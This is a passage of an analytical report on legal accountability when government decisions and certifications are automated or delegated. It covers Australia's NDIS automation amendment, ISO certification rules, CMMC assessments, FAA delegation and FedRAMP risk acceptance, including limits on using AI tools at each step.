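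That argument supports an instrument for objective tests, but it isn't a reason to include discretion in the definition, which covers much harder choices. The government says the instrument will filter those out, so that "truly discretionary or evaluative circumstances" stay with people. That depends on how the chief executive writes each instrument. Officials can easily write an objective test for almost any question if they are willing to leave things out. For example, an official could reduce the question of whether a person needs a support to age, diagnosis and cost, and a program could check all three perfectly but miss the reason this person is different.

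Suppose an instrument provides that the agency always refuses a certain item above a certain price. A participant needs the more expensive model because the cheaper one doesn't fit her wheelchair. Her claim falls within the listed circumstances, so the program refuses it without referring it to anyone. A court would normally call that a fettering of discretion, but here the agency could reply that Parliament authorised the fixed answer. She might respond that the chief executive could not properly have been satisfied that the answer must *always* be no. She can argue this because the amendment requires the instrument to be consistent with how the chief executive could make the determination.

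### The objections

Critics worry most about the amendment's reach. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* describes the amendment as allowing computers to do "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims and payments. That description fits three of the four listed provisions, but the fourth, section 33, governs what goes into many participants' plans. The government says it wants programs to sort supports into consistent groups under that section, but the power is broader than that purpose.

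The minister can also add other provisions of the Act by legislative instrument. If an added provision involves evaluative determinations, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". Brennan and colleagues argue that this could in theory allow the whole scheme to be automated. As far as they know, no earlier Australian law explicitly authorised the automation of discretion. Section 6A of the social security law is already broad enough to cover discretionary decisions, but it does not mention discretion, so an agency that automated those decisions under it would be relying on general words.

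The government replies that it listed only provisions whose automation it had fully worked out. It is considering others, such as checks on whether an applicant meets the age or residence requirements, and wants to add them once the systems are ready, through a minister's instrument that either house of Parliament can veto. Brennan and colleagues argue that if the government can't yet show that a system performs well, Parliament should wait and decide on it later in an Act. OPC's November note supports their position, reporting that the scrutiny committees generally prefer automated decisions to be named in the Act.

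The standard operating procedure gets less scrutiny than the minister's instrument. The chief executive must register it publicly, but Parliament cannot veto it. After a Senate inquiry raised concerns about openness, the government added a requirement to publish each proposed procedure seven days before making it. The Parliament of Australia memorandum presents this as a chance for participants and their organisations to understand the procedure before it takes effect. A disability organisation could read a procedure in a week, but would have very little time to work out which of its members the listed circumstances would cover.

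Brennan and colleagues also doubt that programs can judge individual needs. They argue that simple programs apply fixed categories, while more sophisticated ones rely on patterns in data and can rarely make a nuanced assessment. The first point applies directly to the NDIS amendment, because its procedure requires fixed categories. The claim about sophisticated systems is weaker as a general rule, since such systems keep improving. It is also less relevant to this law, because even if a language model detected the problem with the wheelchair, the procedure would still require the listed answer.

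An opinion piece from UTS (2026) objects to automating questions that have no single right answer, though it concedes that humans don't always make better decisions than machines and compares simple automation to using a calculator. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) went further and asked Parliament to prohibit automated decision-making. The Senate committee still recommended passing the bill. According to The Medical Republic's *NDIS amendments “too far, too fast”*, the committee had received almost 5,000 submissions, most against the bill as it stood. The bill also cut funding and tightened eligibility, so that figure does not show how many people objected to the automation.

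### Whether the named person really answers

Deeming a program's decision to be an office-holder's gives the affected person a decision to challenge and gives a court an office-holder to make orders against. The Parliament of Australia memorandum states that people keep whatever rights they would have had if a human had acted. These can include *judicial review*, in which a court checks whether the decision was lawful, and *merits review*, in which somebody decides the matter afresh, if the Act provides it for a human's action.

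Correcting mistakes is harder. Only the chief executive may substitute another action, because the amendment forbids delegating any power that concerns automation. The government presents this as the highest level of oversight, but Brennan and colleagues see it as a bottleneck. If programs handled all 660,000 daily claims and got one in 10,000 wrong, they would make 66 mistakes a day, and staff who noticed them could not use the substitution power. The chief executive does not have to consider requests, so an individual would approach the office, in the submission's words, "as a supplicant". Brennan and colleagues want officers to be able to make substitutions themselves.

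The ban on delegation makes more sense for the decision to automate than for the correction of individual claims. A chief executive who must personally approve each use of a program can't later blame a junior manager for it. Correcting a claim, however, requires someone who has time to read it. Parliament could have reserved the power to approve programs for the chief executive and let staff correct claims.

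Brennan and colleagues also fear that the amendment weakens internal review. The scheme's Act bars anyone involved in a decision from reviewing it, and the law now treats the chief executive as the maker of every automated decision. The amendment partly answers this by allowing the chief executive to personally review a program's decision despite this bar. The government says that substitution is separate from merits review and does not limit it. On the government's account, a participant can still seek an ordinary review without waiting for the chief executive to substitute a decision.

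Two other provisions weaken the duties that come with the deeming clause. A program's action is not invalid merely because the chief executive failed to take all reasonable steps, as the law requires, to ensure that the program does only what a human could validly do, or because the person was not told that a program acted. The government is concerned that one missed audit could otherwise cast doubt on thousands of payments that people depend on. This is a fair reason to protect payments but a weaker one to protect refusals, and the provisions protect both. A court can still find a refusal invalid on other grounds, but not merely because the agency failed to test its software.

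The reporting rules have a similar gap. Each year the agency must publish the kinds of substitution the chief executive made and the kinds of automated action the chief executive found to be wrong, but it need not publish how many there were. If a report listed few mistakes, readers could not tell whether the software worked well or the agency had barely looked. The government plans testing, monitoring and internal audits, and the minister can make specific steps compulsory. The public would learn much more from a published error rate, based on a random sample of decisions, than from a list of kinds.

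A deeming clause also applies only to what the program itself does under the clause. According to the memorandum, an agency generally needs no statutory authority for software that only assists a human decision-maker. Brennan and colleagues describe plans for a new assessment of participants' needs in which staff would interview the participant but could no longer amend the funding plan the software generated. The government's consultation papers treated the assessment as an input to the decision, not as a reviewable decision. Brennan and colleagues argue that a tribunal could therefore order a new assessment but could not change the plan directly. If that is right, a participant might have fewer protections when a person formally approves the software's figure than when the law treats the software's output as a decision.

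Deeming reliably assigns accountability, but that accountability is effective only when other rules let people discover errors and get them corrected. The NDIS amendment includes some of these rules, since it preserves existing appeals and requires the agency to publish which provisions it has automated. It is weakest on ordinary mistakes that nobody appeals, because the staff who might notice them cannot substitute the right answer and the one person who can has no duty to check.

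### Plans for a general law

The royal commission on Robodebt, the government's unlawful debt-recovery scheme, recommended in July 2023 that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from late 2024. In November 2025, OPC reported that the department was preparing legislation with a standard set of provisions that would apply whenever another Act or an instrument triggered them. The March 2026 note no longer mentioned the legislation, but iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has since put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework, as one of five priorities for AI safety.

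Parliament authorised the automation of evaluative decisions in the NDIS before it had a general standard for such laws. On 7 September 2026, less than three weeks after the NDIS amendment became law, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill to create one. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. Chaney argues that without a general standard, governments fix systems one at a time after complaints, as happened with an aged care tool whose results assessors could not override.

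Chaney describes consulting some 760 constituents in a single electorate, and more than 80 per cent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them. This is weak evidence of national opinion. A stronger argument for her bill is that it would set one mandatory standard for the whole of government. The framework that OPC described would apply to a law only when an Act or instrument triggered it, so section 6A of the social security law could keep its brief wording and very wide scope until somebody chose to bring it under the framework.

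## Certifying: assessors, certification bodies and their tools

Australia's Parliament could let a program decide disability claims because Parliament had created the power to decide them. A certifier, by contrast, is often a private company, usually paid by the firm that wants the certificate. The certifier's authority comes from contracts, published standards and, in some sectors, a law that makes its certificate a condition of doing business. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards for certifiers but, according to its *Conformity assessment*, does not certify anyone itself.

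### Evaluation, review and decision

Suppose a company wants a certificate for the bicycle helmets it makes. The certifier would normally work to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. In the *evaluation*, the certifier's engineers test the helmets, perhaps visit the factory, and record whether the product meets each requirement. In the *review*, somebody who took no part in the evaluation checks that the evidence is complete and supports the results. The *decision* is whether to grant or refuse the certificate.

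The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certification body to keep authority over and responsibility for its certification decisions. The body must assign at least one person who took no part in the evaluation to make the decision. The same person may also do the review, so the minimum is two people for each certificate, even at a small certification body.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets similar rules for bodies that certify management systems, such as a company's procedures for quality or information security. Under the 2015 edition, the audit team recommends whether to certify, and people outside that team decide. The certification body may hire outside auditors but may not outsource the decision.

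Separating the roles protects against bias and mistakes. An auditor who has spent days with a client's staff may want to please them or may hope for more work from the client. An auditor may also miss something that a second person could catch. Software affects these two protections differently.

### How accreditation works

Anyone can print a certificate, so customers and regulators need a way to tell which certifiers to trust. An accreditation body examines a certifier's competence, impartiality and procedures, and accredits it for a defined scope. Accreditation bodies include UKAS in the United Kingdom, DAkkS in Germany and NATA in Australia. According to BIPM's *Global ACI*, Global Accreditation Cooperation took over as the single international authority on accreditation on 1 January 2026.

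A certifier usually becomes an authorised organisation through accreditation, but it still makes its own certification decisions. The accreditor can suspend a certifier that works badly, but it can't grant a certificate to a helmet company. Some laws require a further step. For example, a body that certifies medical devices in the European Union needs a designation from a national authority.

Accreditors assess how certifiers work, so they also have a say over the software certifiers use. In *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (March 2026), UKAS and DAkkS reminded certifiers, laboratories and inspection bodies to notify their accreditor when they adopt AI. The notice should describe the system and its training data, where in the process the body uses it, and how heavily the body relies on it. The accreditor can then decide whether to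 carry out an extra assessment.

### Who may do what in CMMC

The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how well contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information. Level 2 covers 110 security requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which assessors test against 320 detailed objectives. A contractor can assess itself for some purposes and must also affirm its compliance, but an outside assessor issues the certificate.

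The defence department's chief information officer sets the requirements. eCFR's *Accreditation Body*, part of the online federal code, allows the program only one accreditation body at a time. The Cyber AB (2026), a nonprofit, fills that role. It approves the assessment companies, publishes a list of them and makes the final decision on appeals that reach it, but it does not certify contractors. The department's program office can review its decisions.

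The assessment companies are called CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations, or C3PAOs. The Cyber AB counted more than 110 of them in August 2026, about 80 per cent small businesses. eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* authorizes them to issue certificates. A defence contractor therefore gets its certificate from another private company that it has chosen and hired.

Individual assessors have much less power. eCFR's *CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)* requires them to have at least three years' experience in cybersecurity and one in assessment or audit, and requires more of lead assessors. Assessors examine the contractor's systems "in support of" a C3PAO. They determine whether the contractor meets each requirement, but a qualified assessor who leaves the C3PAO cannot certify anyone.

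Each assessment team needs a lead assessor and at least one other. Another certified assessor, from outside the team, must check the data for accuracy and completeness before the C3PAO uploads it to a government system. In the last step, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the federal rules, that system automatically passes the results to the department's supplier database.

This resembles the separation in ISO/IEC 17065 but is weaker. The rule bars the quality reviewer from the assessment team but does not give that reviewer the decision to certify. Under the rule, the C3PAO, as a company, issues the certificates. The rule also requires C3PAOs to meet a different standard, ISO/IEC 17020, which covers inspection bodies. C3PAOs and their assessors must also follow a procedural guide from The Cyber AB, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Updates Coming to the CMMC Level 2 Procedural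 Guide in December* (2025) explains.

A contractor that disagrees with the result appeals first to the C3PAO and then to The Cyber AB. Under eCFR's *CMMC PMO*, the program office investigates when someone questions a contractor's status, and it may send government assessors from a unit called DIBCAC. If they find that the contractor falls short, their result takes precedence over the existing status. The department then updates its database, and the contractor may face the usual remedies for breach of contract. The contractor has 21 days to appeal a DIBCAC assessment.

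The D.C. Circuit warned in the telephone case that a vague claim to final authority does not make an unlawful delegation to outsiders lawful. The defence department's claim is more definite, because it can repeat the assessment itself and substitute its own result. But it needs a reason to check, so if nobody reports a problem, a mistaken certificate may stand until it expires after three years.

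The department also decides whether its contracts require a certificate. On 13 July 2026 it suspended the phase that would have required outside assessments in many contracts from 10 November, after suppliers complained of costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. Under DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, program managers must require only self-assessments during the suspension, and contracting officers must remove requirements for outside assessment from existing contracts. The suspension was still in place at the 18 November congressional hearing described in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

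About 2,000 contractors had obtained certificates by August. The suspension did not change any finding about their security, but it removed much of the certificates' legal effect. The certificates' commercial effect has lasted longer. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirements for their subcontractors. The survey came from Redspin, whose vice president is a lead CMMC assessor, so the company has an interest in continued demand.

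### AI tools in a CMMC assessment

The federal rule's provisions on the accreditation body, the C3PAOs and the assessors do not mention AI. They neither permit nor forbid an assessor to use a language model.

Assessors may handle assessment information only on equipment and cloud services that their C3PAO provides and that have passed a government assessment. An assessor who pastes a contractor's network diagram into a public chatbot therefore breaks the rule. A C3PAO that runs a model inside its own assessed systems does not break that provision. The C3PAO must keep the materials it generates during an assessment for six years, presumably including prompts and drafts.

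The restriction has an exception that could matter more as contractors buy AI tools. Assessors may use the contractor's tools to evaluate evidence inside the contractor's systems. This makes sense for opening a log on the machine that stores it, but read literally, the exception could also let an assessor rely on the contractor's compliance software to interpret the log. The contractor would then supply both the evidence and the first interpretation of it.

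In its August 2026 response to the defence department's request for ideas on reform, the Cyber AB wrote that AI "cannot act as the sole authority" in issuing a certificate, determining conformity or reaching final technical conclusions. It wanted the program to explore AI within that limit, and complained that the rule mostly compels a manual approach. This is the accreditation body's view in a consultation, so it does not fill the gap in the rule. The phrase "sole authority" is also ambiguous, because a company could arguably satisfy it with an assessor who approves whatever the model proposes.

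The Cyber AB's letter relies on ISO/IEC 17020:2026, the new edition of the inspection standard. UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* gives the edition's publication date as 27 March 2026 and allows inspection bodies three years to adopt it. But the CMMC rule still incorporates the 2012 edition. Until the department amends the rule, C3PAOs may have to satisfy the 2012 edition for the government and the new one for their accreditation. The 2012 edition already had requirements for computers and automated equipment, so a C3PAO can't treat an AI tool as unregulated just because that edition doesn't name it.

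### Notified bodies and aircraft manufacturers

European medical device law and American aviation law draw the boundary in different places. In the EU, the manufacturer of a higher-risk device needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the main law on medical devices, lets a notified body subcontract parts of an audit, but not a whole audit, the final review or the decision. The people with overall responsibility for the final review and the decision must be its own employees, and the final reviewers must not have carried out the assessment.

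The ban on subcontracting would make it hard for a notified body to justify sending a device's file to a software vendor for a final verdict. Running the vendor's model on the body's own computers would avoid that problem, but there would still be no employee who had made the decision.

Notified bodies have strong reasons to automate the earlier work. RAPS's *Euro Convergence experts share insights on AI for submissions, conformity assessments* reports that the lawyer Erik Vollebregt told a 2026 conference in Lisbon that AI was arriving as notified bodies faced a backlog and tried to cut costs. The panel's experts agreed that the manufacturer or authority using an AI system is responsible for the accuracy of its output. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the notified bodies' association, concerns the EU law that governs AI systems, including AI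 in medical devices, which is a separate issue from using AI to certify devices.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shares much more of its power. By statute, it may let qualified private persons carry out the tests and inspections for a certificate, and even issue the certificate. Under a 2005 rule, it can authorise a unit inside a manufacturer to check the company's aircraft against FAA standards and make findings on the FAA's behalf. This gives the FAA access to engineers who know the design, but the company that wants the approval pays them.

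Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed the weakness of the arrangement. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the relevant safety work to Boeing's unit. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure and react correctly within seconds. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know the full extent of the change.

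Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed the conditions. The FAA must now approve each new member of a manufacturer's unit individually, and a manufacturer may not interfere with members' work for the FAA. Applicants must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input. The FAA may not delegate certain findings on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave.

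The last change is the most useful for thinking about AI. Boeing's engineers could check a calculation correctly and still reach a wrong finding, because the calculation assumed that pilots would react as Boeing expected. A certifier's software can contain similar assumptions. If a tool treats a written password policy as proof that staff follow it, every finding it drafts on passwords will share that mistake. The certifier has to find such assumptions before relying on the tool, and reading the tool's findings may not reveal them.

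The FAA can also vary how much it delegates. It took back from Boeing the power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. A regulator or certifier could introduce an AI tool in the same way, comparing the tool's findings with those of people on similar cases.

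Aviation regulators have mostly addressed AI as part of the product. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency proposed detailed guidance on making AI trustworthy. The guidance helps assessors judge an AI system in a cockpit, but it doesn't settle who may sign a finding that a language model drafted.

### What an AI tool may do at each step

UKAS and DAkkS state the clearest limit in their bulletin, which sorts uses of AI into administrative support, advice to a decision-maker, and attempts to delegate the decision. They say that the "review and decision function" must not be delegated to an AI system under current accreditation frameworks. If a standard assigns the certification decision to a competent person, they add, better technical specifications do not remove this limit. The bulletin creates no new requirements, so the limit's authority comes from the standards it interprets.

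The same tool can be used for administration or for the assessment itself. UKAS and DAkkS give the example of translation. Translating an internal email about a meeting is administrative, but translating a technical document that an assessor will use as evidence is part of the assessment, because a mistranslated limit or test result can change the outcome.

NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) sets out the new requirements for inspection bodies. A body that uses AI must ensure the technology suits the task, protect its data and maintain the software. Its methods must address where an inspector's judgement may rely on technology and how to treat results from AI. Authorised personnel must approve the report or certificate.

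The table applies these rules, together with ISO/IEC 17065 and 17021-1, to a typical certification.

| Step | Possible use of AI | What the rules permit |
|---|---|---|
| **Application** | Check that the file is complete; suggest which sites to sample | Permitted, if the body protects the client's data and stays responsible for the plan |
| **Evaluation** | Compare records with requirements; draft findings | Permitted as support, if the body has validated the tool and competent people oversee it |
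| **Review** | Point out contradictions or missing evidence | Permitted as support; the tool may not replace the reviewer |
| **Decision** | Set out the evidence for and against a certificate | Permitted as support; an authorised person must decide |
| **Issue** | Produce the certificate and update a register | Permitted once the person has decided |
| **Surveillance** | Watch for changes after certification | Permitted for raising concerns; suspending or withdrawing a certificate needs a new human decision |

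The requirement on software changes may be the hardest to meet in practice. NATA reports that an inspection body must authorise, document and validate any change to its software before using it, including changes to off-the-shelf products. Many companies use a language model through a vendor that can update it at any time, so an inspection body may end up using a different model from the one it validated. The body can ask the vendor to keep a fixed version available, and can rerun its tests before switching to a new one.

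Anastasopoulos (2026), who works for the accreditation body PJLA, argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* that ISO's standards already govern AI well because they regulate responsibility, competence and results regardless of the technology. His case is strong on responsibility, since a certifier cannot shift responsibility to its software under any of these standards. It is weaker on accuracy. The standards require a body to validate its tools but do not generally set a maximum error rate, so two bodies could validate the same model to very different levels of accuracy.

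He also describes a 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17067, a standard on certification schemes, that covers conformity assessment carried out *exclusively* by automated tools. The draft treats those who design, deploy or operate such tools as indirectly performing the assessment. It seems to anticipate assessments with no human assessor, whereas UKAS and DAkkS require a human to make the decision. These positions are compatible if software does all the testing and a person decides on the certificate. But a scheme that doesn't use ISO/IEC 17065 or a similar standard might leave out that person, and the draft would then identify who was responsible without requiring anyone to decide.

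### When the evaluator and the decider read the same output

The rules on separation assume that a second person will look at the evidence independently. Suppose an assessor asks a model to summarise 300 documents from a contractor and writes findings based on the summary. The reviewer then reads the findings and the same summary. Two qualified people have approved the result, as the rules require, but perhaps neither has read the document that shows a problem.

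An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an assessor and a reviewer check the original evidence independently, and each misses a particular defect 10 per cent of the time. Both miss it in 1 case in 100. Now suppose both work from a model's summary that omits the defect in 5 per cent of cases. When the summary mentions the defect, each person misses it only 2 per cent of the time. When the summary omits it, neither looks any further, so overall both miss the defect in at least 5 cases in 100.

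Each person now misses the defect about 7 per cent of the time, less often than before, but both miss it about 5 per cent of the time, five times as often as before. A certifier that tested its staff one at a time would see only the improvement and conclude that the tool had helped.

Under the same assumptions, the pair does better than before if a better model omits the defect from its summary in fewer than about 1 case in 100. The comparison also overstates how well the old method worked, because reviewers have always depended heavily on the evaluator's report and their mistakes were never fully independent. However, the evaluator who wrote that report had normally seen the evidence.

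Separating the reviewer from the assessor still protects against partiality. A reviewer who has never met the client has less reason to excuse a failing, even if both use the same software. Even this protection weakens if the assessor chooses which documents the model reads or how to phrase the question. An assessor who wants the client to pass could leave out unfavourable records, and the reviewer would see a fluent summary of the rest. The reviewer therefore needs a list of everything the client supplied, as well as the assessor's instructions to the model.

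Clients can also learn to write documents that the tool will rate favourably. Human assessors already encourage this sort of writing. The Cyber AB, which had to pass a security assessment itself, describes preparing risk assessments to match "assessor keyword requirements". If many C3PAOs used the same model, contractors could test their documents against it until they passed, and both the assessor and the reviewer would then read a favourable summary of text written to get that result.

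UKAS and DAkkS tell certifiers to allow for *automation bias* and suggest cross-checking AI results against established procedures, but their bulletin does not require the reviewer to use a different source from the evaluator. ISO/IEC 17065 helps somewhat because it requires the decision to be based on all the information related to the evaluation, and a model's summary is only part of that information. But certifiers have long allowed the people making the decision to work from reports, so an accreditor would have to insist on a stricter reading.

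A certifier could require the reviewer to open the original evidence for a random sample of requirements. If the reviewer does this for one requirement in five and spots 90 per cent of the defects in the sample, the chance of catching a single defect that the model omitted is 18 per cent. If the model makes the same omission in ten cases, the chance of catching at least one of them rises to about 86 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a tool keeps missing the same kind of defect, but it does little to protect any one certificate. For the requirements that matter most, the reviewer would have to check the originals every time. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

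These choices will matter more if CMMC's rules change as The Cyber AB hopes. The letter that asks the defence department to explore AI also asks it to reduce the minimum number of assessors. For simple cases, one lead assessor would do the work and a second would check its quality. Either change could save small contractors money. If both were made, a certificate might depend on two people and one AI summary, and the current rule would not require the second person to check the evidence behind it.

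## Accepting: who takes the remaining risk

An organisation that uses a certified product still bears the remaining risk, so somebody there has to decide whether that risk is tolerable. In US federal agencies, a senior official must formally accept the risk before the agency may operate an information system. For cloud services, a separate body, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), organises assessments that all agencies can share. For years, many people mistook FedRAMP's approval for the official's.

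### What the authorising official signs

Agencies follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Risk Management Framework (NIST SP 800-37). They categorise a system by how much harm a failure could do, choose and install security measures, assess those measures, decide whether to authorise the system, and monitor it afterwards.

The *authorising official* decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A 2024 memorandum published by FedRAMP, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, describes this person as a senior official or executive with authority to formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. The official signs an *authorization to operate*, which records how much risk the agency will tolerate.

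Suppose a benefits agency wants to keep documents in a commercial cloud service, and an assessment shows that the provider would need two days to restore them after a failure. The official might accept that delay for old training manuals but refuse it for the files that staff need to make weekly payments. The assessment is the same in both cases, so only somebody who knows what the agency will use the service for can say whether two days is too long.

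NIST SP 800-37 lets the official appoint a representative to run almost all of this process, but the representative may not make or sign the authorization decision. Only government personnel may serve as authorizing officials, even though a contractor may understand the service better than the official does. The restriction rests on responsibility rather than competence, since federal law makes agency heads responsible for deciding what security their agencies need, and the public will expect the agency to explain if the payments stop.

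### An approval that looked like permission

Until 2026, a cloud service that completed FedRAMP's process received a "FedRAMP authorization". FedRAMP described the resulting confusion in RFC-0020, a January 2026 proposal. Providers often took the word "authorization" to mean that any agency could use their service immediately. Federal employees often believed they could use an authorised service without their agency's oversight. Some security officials adopted services believing that FedRAMP or another agency was overseeing those services, sometimes without reading the package of security information that FedRAMP supplies for that decision.

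FedRAMP gave no figures and allowed that the behaviour might be limited, but public comments on the proposal provided some evidence of it. In a February notice, FedRAMP (2026) reported that many commenters treated a "Moderate" label as acceptance of the risk of using a service at that level. FedRAMP replied that it has no authority to accept that risk for an agency. In March it repeated that its approvals are not government-wide permissions and that an agency must always review the package itself.

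FedRAMP first proposed two new labels, "Certified" and "Validated", with six levels each. After commenters objected that this would create more confusion, FedRAMP chose "certification", which the FedRAMP Authorization Act already uses to define an authorization. On 4 May 2026, FedRAMP (2026) replaced "authorization" with "certification" and the old impact levels with classes A to D. The Consolidated Rules, which bring the program's requirements together, followed on 24 June.

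A *FedRAMP certification* now means that a service has completed FedRAMP's process and agencies have a package of information to use in their own decisions. The certification's class describes how much information the package contains and how thorough the assessment was, not how secure the service is overall. An *authorization to operate* is an agency's decision to run a particular system and accept the risk.

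The new vocabulary has not ended the confusion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a law firm's summary, correctly distinguishes the two approvals but describes the classes as levels of security. In November, FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification to AI company* reported that a new certification "allows" two agencies to use a product, but each agency still needs its own authorization.

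Under the 2024 memorandum, FedRAMP's Director decides how much risk is acceptable in a service that carries the FedRAMP label, while an agency's official decides how much is acceptable for that agency. A service can therefore deserve its certification and still be a bad choice for the payment files.

### Checking that a measure works

FedRAMP has two paths to certification. Rev5, the older one, relies heavily on written descriptions of security controls and will close to new applications on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Under the newer path, 20x, FedRAMP asks providers to measure results through Key Security Indicators, which cover matters such as restricting network traffic and logging changes.

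Both paths now distinguish verification from validation. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses the example of a firewall whose rules, according to the provider's documents, block certain traffic. *Verification* establishes that those rules are in place, and *validation* establishes that the firewall actually blocks the traffic, for example through figures on what it stopped and let through. A firewall can pass verification and fail validation if the traffic reaches the system by another route.

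On the 20x path, FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules (2026) set how many automated methods a provider needs for each indicator. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets how often the provider must check its machines.

| Class | Earlier level | Automated methods per indicator | Longest interval between machine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | None; a new class for pilot use | Optional | One month, recommended |
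| **B** | Low | At least one, recommended | Seven days, required |
| **C** | Moderate | At least two, required | Three days, required |
| **D** | High | At least four, required | No figure yet for 20x |

Class D is still under development on this path, and FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a pilot in October 2026.

Automated validation here does not have to involve AI, and the rule on automated methods does not mention it. A short script could compare the firewall's settings with an approved list every night. Another program could try to open a forbidden connection and record whether it succeeded. A provider might also add a language model to interpret the results.

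The number of methods is a rough guide to how good the evidence is. Two scripts that read the same settings file count as two methods, but both will miss the problem if the file does not match what the firewall is doing. A program that tries the connection would catch it. A provider could meet the Class C minimum with or without such a program, so somebody has to look at what the methods test.

Much of that work falls to independent assessors, who examine services in classes B to D at least once a year. They must inspect the measures directly, reading the underlying code where appropriate, and may not rely only on documents or screenshots. In its assessment guidance, FedRAMP also wants them to question the provider's engineers about design choices and likely failures, then test the answers.

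### Assessors stop recommending

On the program path, FedRAMP reviews a service directly, without an agency sponsor. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that assessors on this path no longer make an overall recommendation on certification. They summarise how they tested each requirement and what they found, including failures and points the provider disputes. The provider includes these summaries in its package and is responsible for the package's accuracy. The assessor checks that the provider has not changed the summaries' meaning.

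Assessors still make recommendations on the older agency path, where one agency sponsors a service. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Playbook*, the agency reviews the package and the assessment report, the provider fixes problems, the agency makes its final review and authorises the service, and then FedRAMP conducts its own review. In most cases, the authorising official relies on the assessor to oversee the assessment on the agency's behalf and provide a complete recommendation.

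On this path an official accepts the risk before FedRAMP certifies the service. The provider cannot obtain certification until the sponsor has sent FedRAMP a signed authorization letter. This order may help explain the old confusion, because by the time a second agency sees the service on FedRAMP's list, a government official has already accepted its risks, but only for the first agency's use. When FedRAMP certifies a service that no agency has sponsored, a second agency has no earlier authorization letter to rely on.

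Ending the recommendation removes a sentence that a busy official could copy into an approval. It also removes the conclusion of someone who has examined the service closely, which an official with little technical support might badly need. Such an official may treat the certification as a recommendation instead. The summaries will help only if they make clear which risks matter to a customer, as FedRAMP asks in its guidance.

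### One failed check

Suppose the benefits agency's document service has a Class C certification on the 20x path. An engineer at the provider changes a firewall setting by mistake, making a database reachable from the internet.

A script should find the open connection within three days. The provider must treat the failed check as a vulnerability and deal with it. If the script breaks and stops checking, that also counts as a vulnerability. These rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

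Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the provider should evaluate the flaw within five days. It must decide whether the flaw is reachable from the internet and whether an attacker could probably exploit it, and rate the likely effect on agencies from N0 (almost none) to N5 (debilitating for more than one agency). This rating largely determines what the agency's official will hear about the flaw, and how soon.

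If the provider rates the open database N4, because it could disrupt several agencies or debilitate one, the provider should reduce the danger within four days of the evaluation. Until then, it should treat the flaw as a reportable incident. Davis Wright Tremaine says incident reports go to FedRAMP and every affected agency, with the first due within one business day at the latest. The official can then tell staff to stop uploading files while the provider closes the connection.

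If the provider rates the same flaw N2 because it expects only "narrow" effects, it should reduce the danger within 48 days. The agency may first learn of the flaw from a monthly report. Agencies *should* review these reports at reasonable intervals, but they are not required to. FedRAMP also advises them to filter the data automatically and, in most cases, to read only about flaws rated above N2 that are overdue or "accepted", so an official who follows this advice may never learn of the open database.

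The official's involvement therefore depends on the provider's judgement. Lunato and Hughes, two security specialists writing on a vendor's blog, call the new rules a step in the right direction but object that the provider can still set the impact rating arbitrarily. Even an honest provider may get the rating wrong, because it knows how its database works but may not know that the benefits agency has started using it to store the addresses of people hiding from violent partners.

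The word "accepted" can also mislead. A provider must label a flaw an *accepted vulnerability* if it has not fully dealt with the flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or does not intend to. The agency does not have to agree. An official who sees "accepted" in a report could easily assume that someone with authority in the government has agreed to the risk, which is the same kind of mistake that led FedRAMP to stop using "authorization".

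Once the authorizing official learns of the flaw, they can keep using the service, protect the files in some other way, or withdraw the authorization to operate. Under FedRAMP's (2026) agency rules, the agency must notify FedRAMP, and should notify the provider, if the official's concerns would probably lead to withdrawal. The rules set no fixed deadline for the official to respond. If the official does nothing, the authorization stays in force until it expires or somebody withdraws it.

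### Results so far

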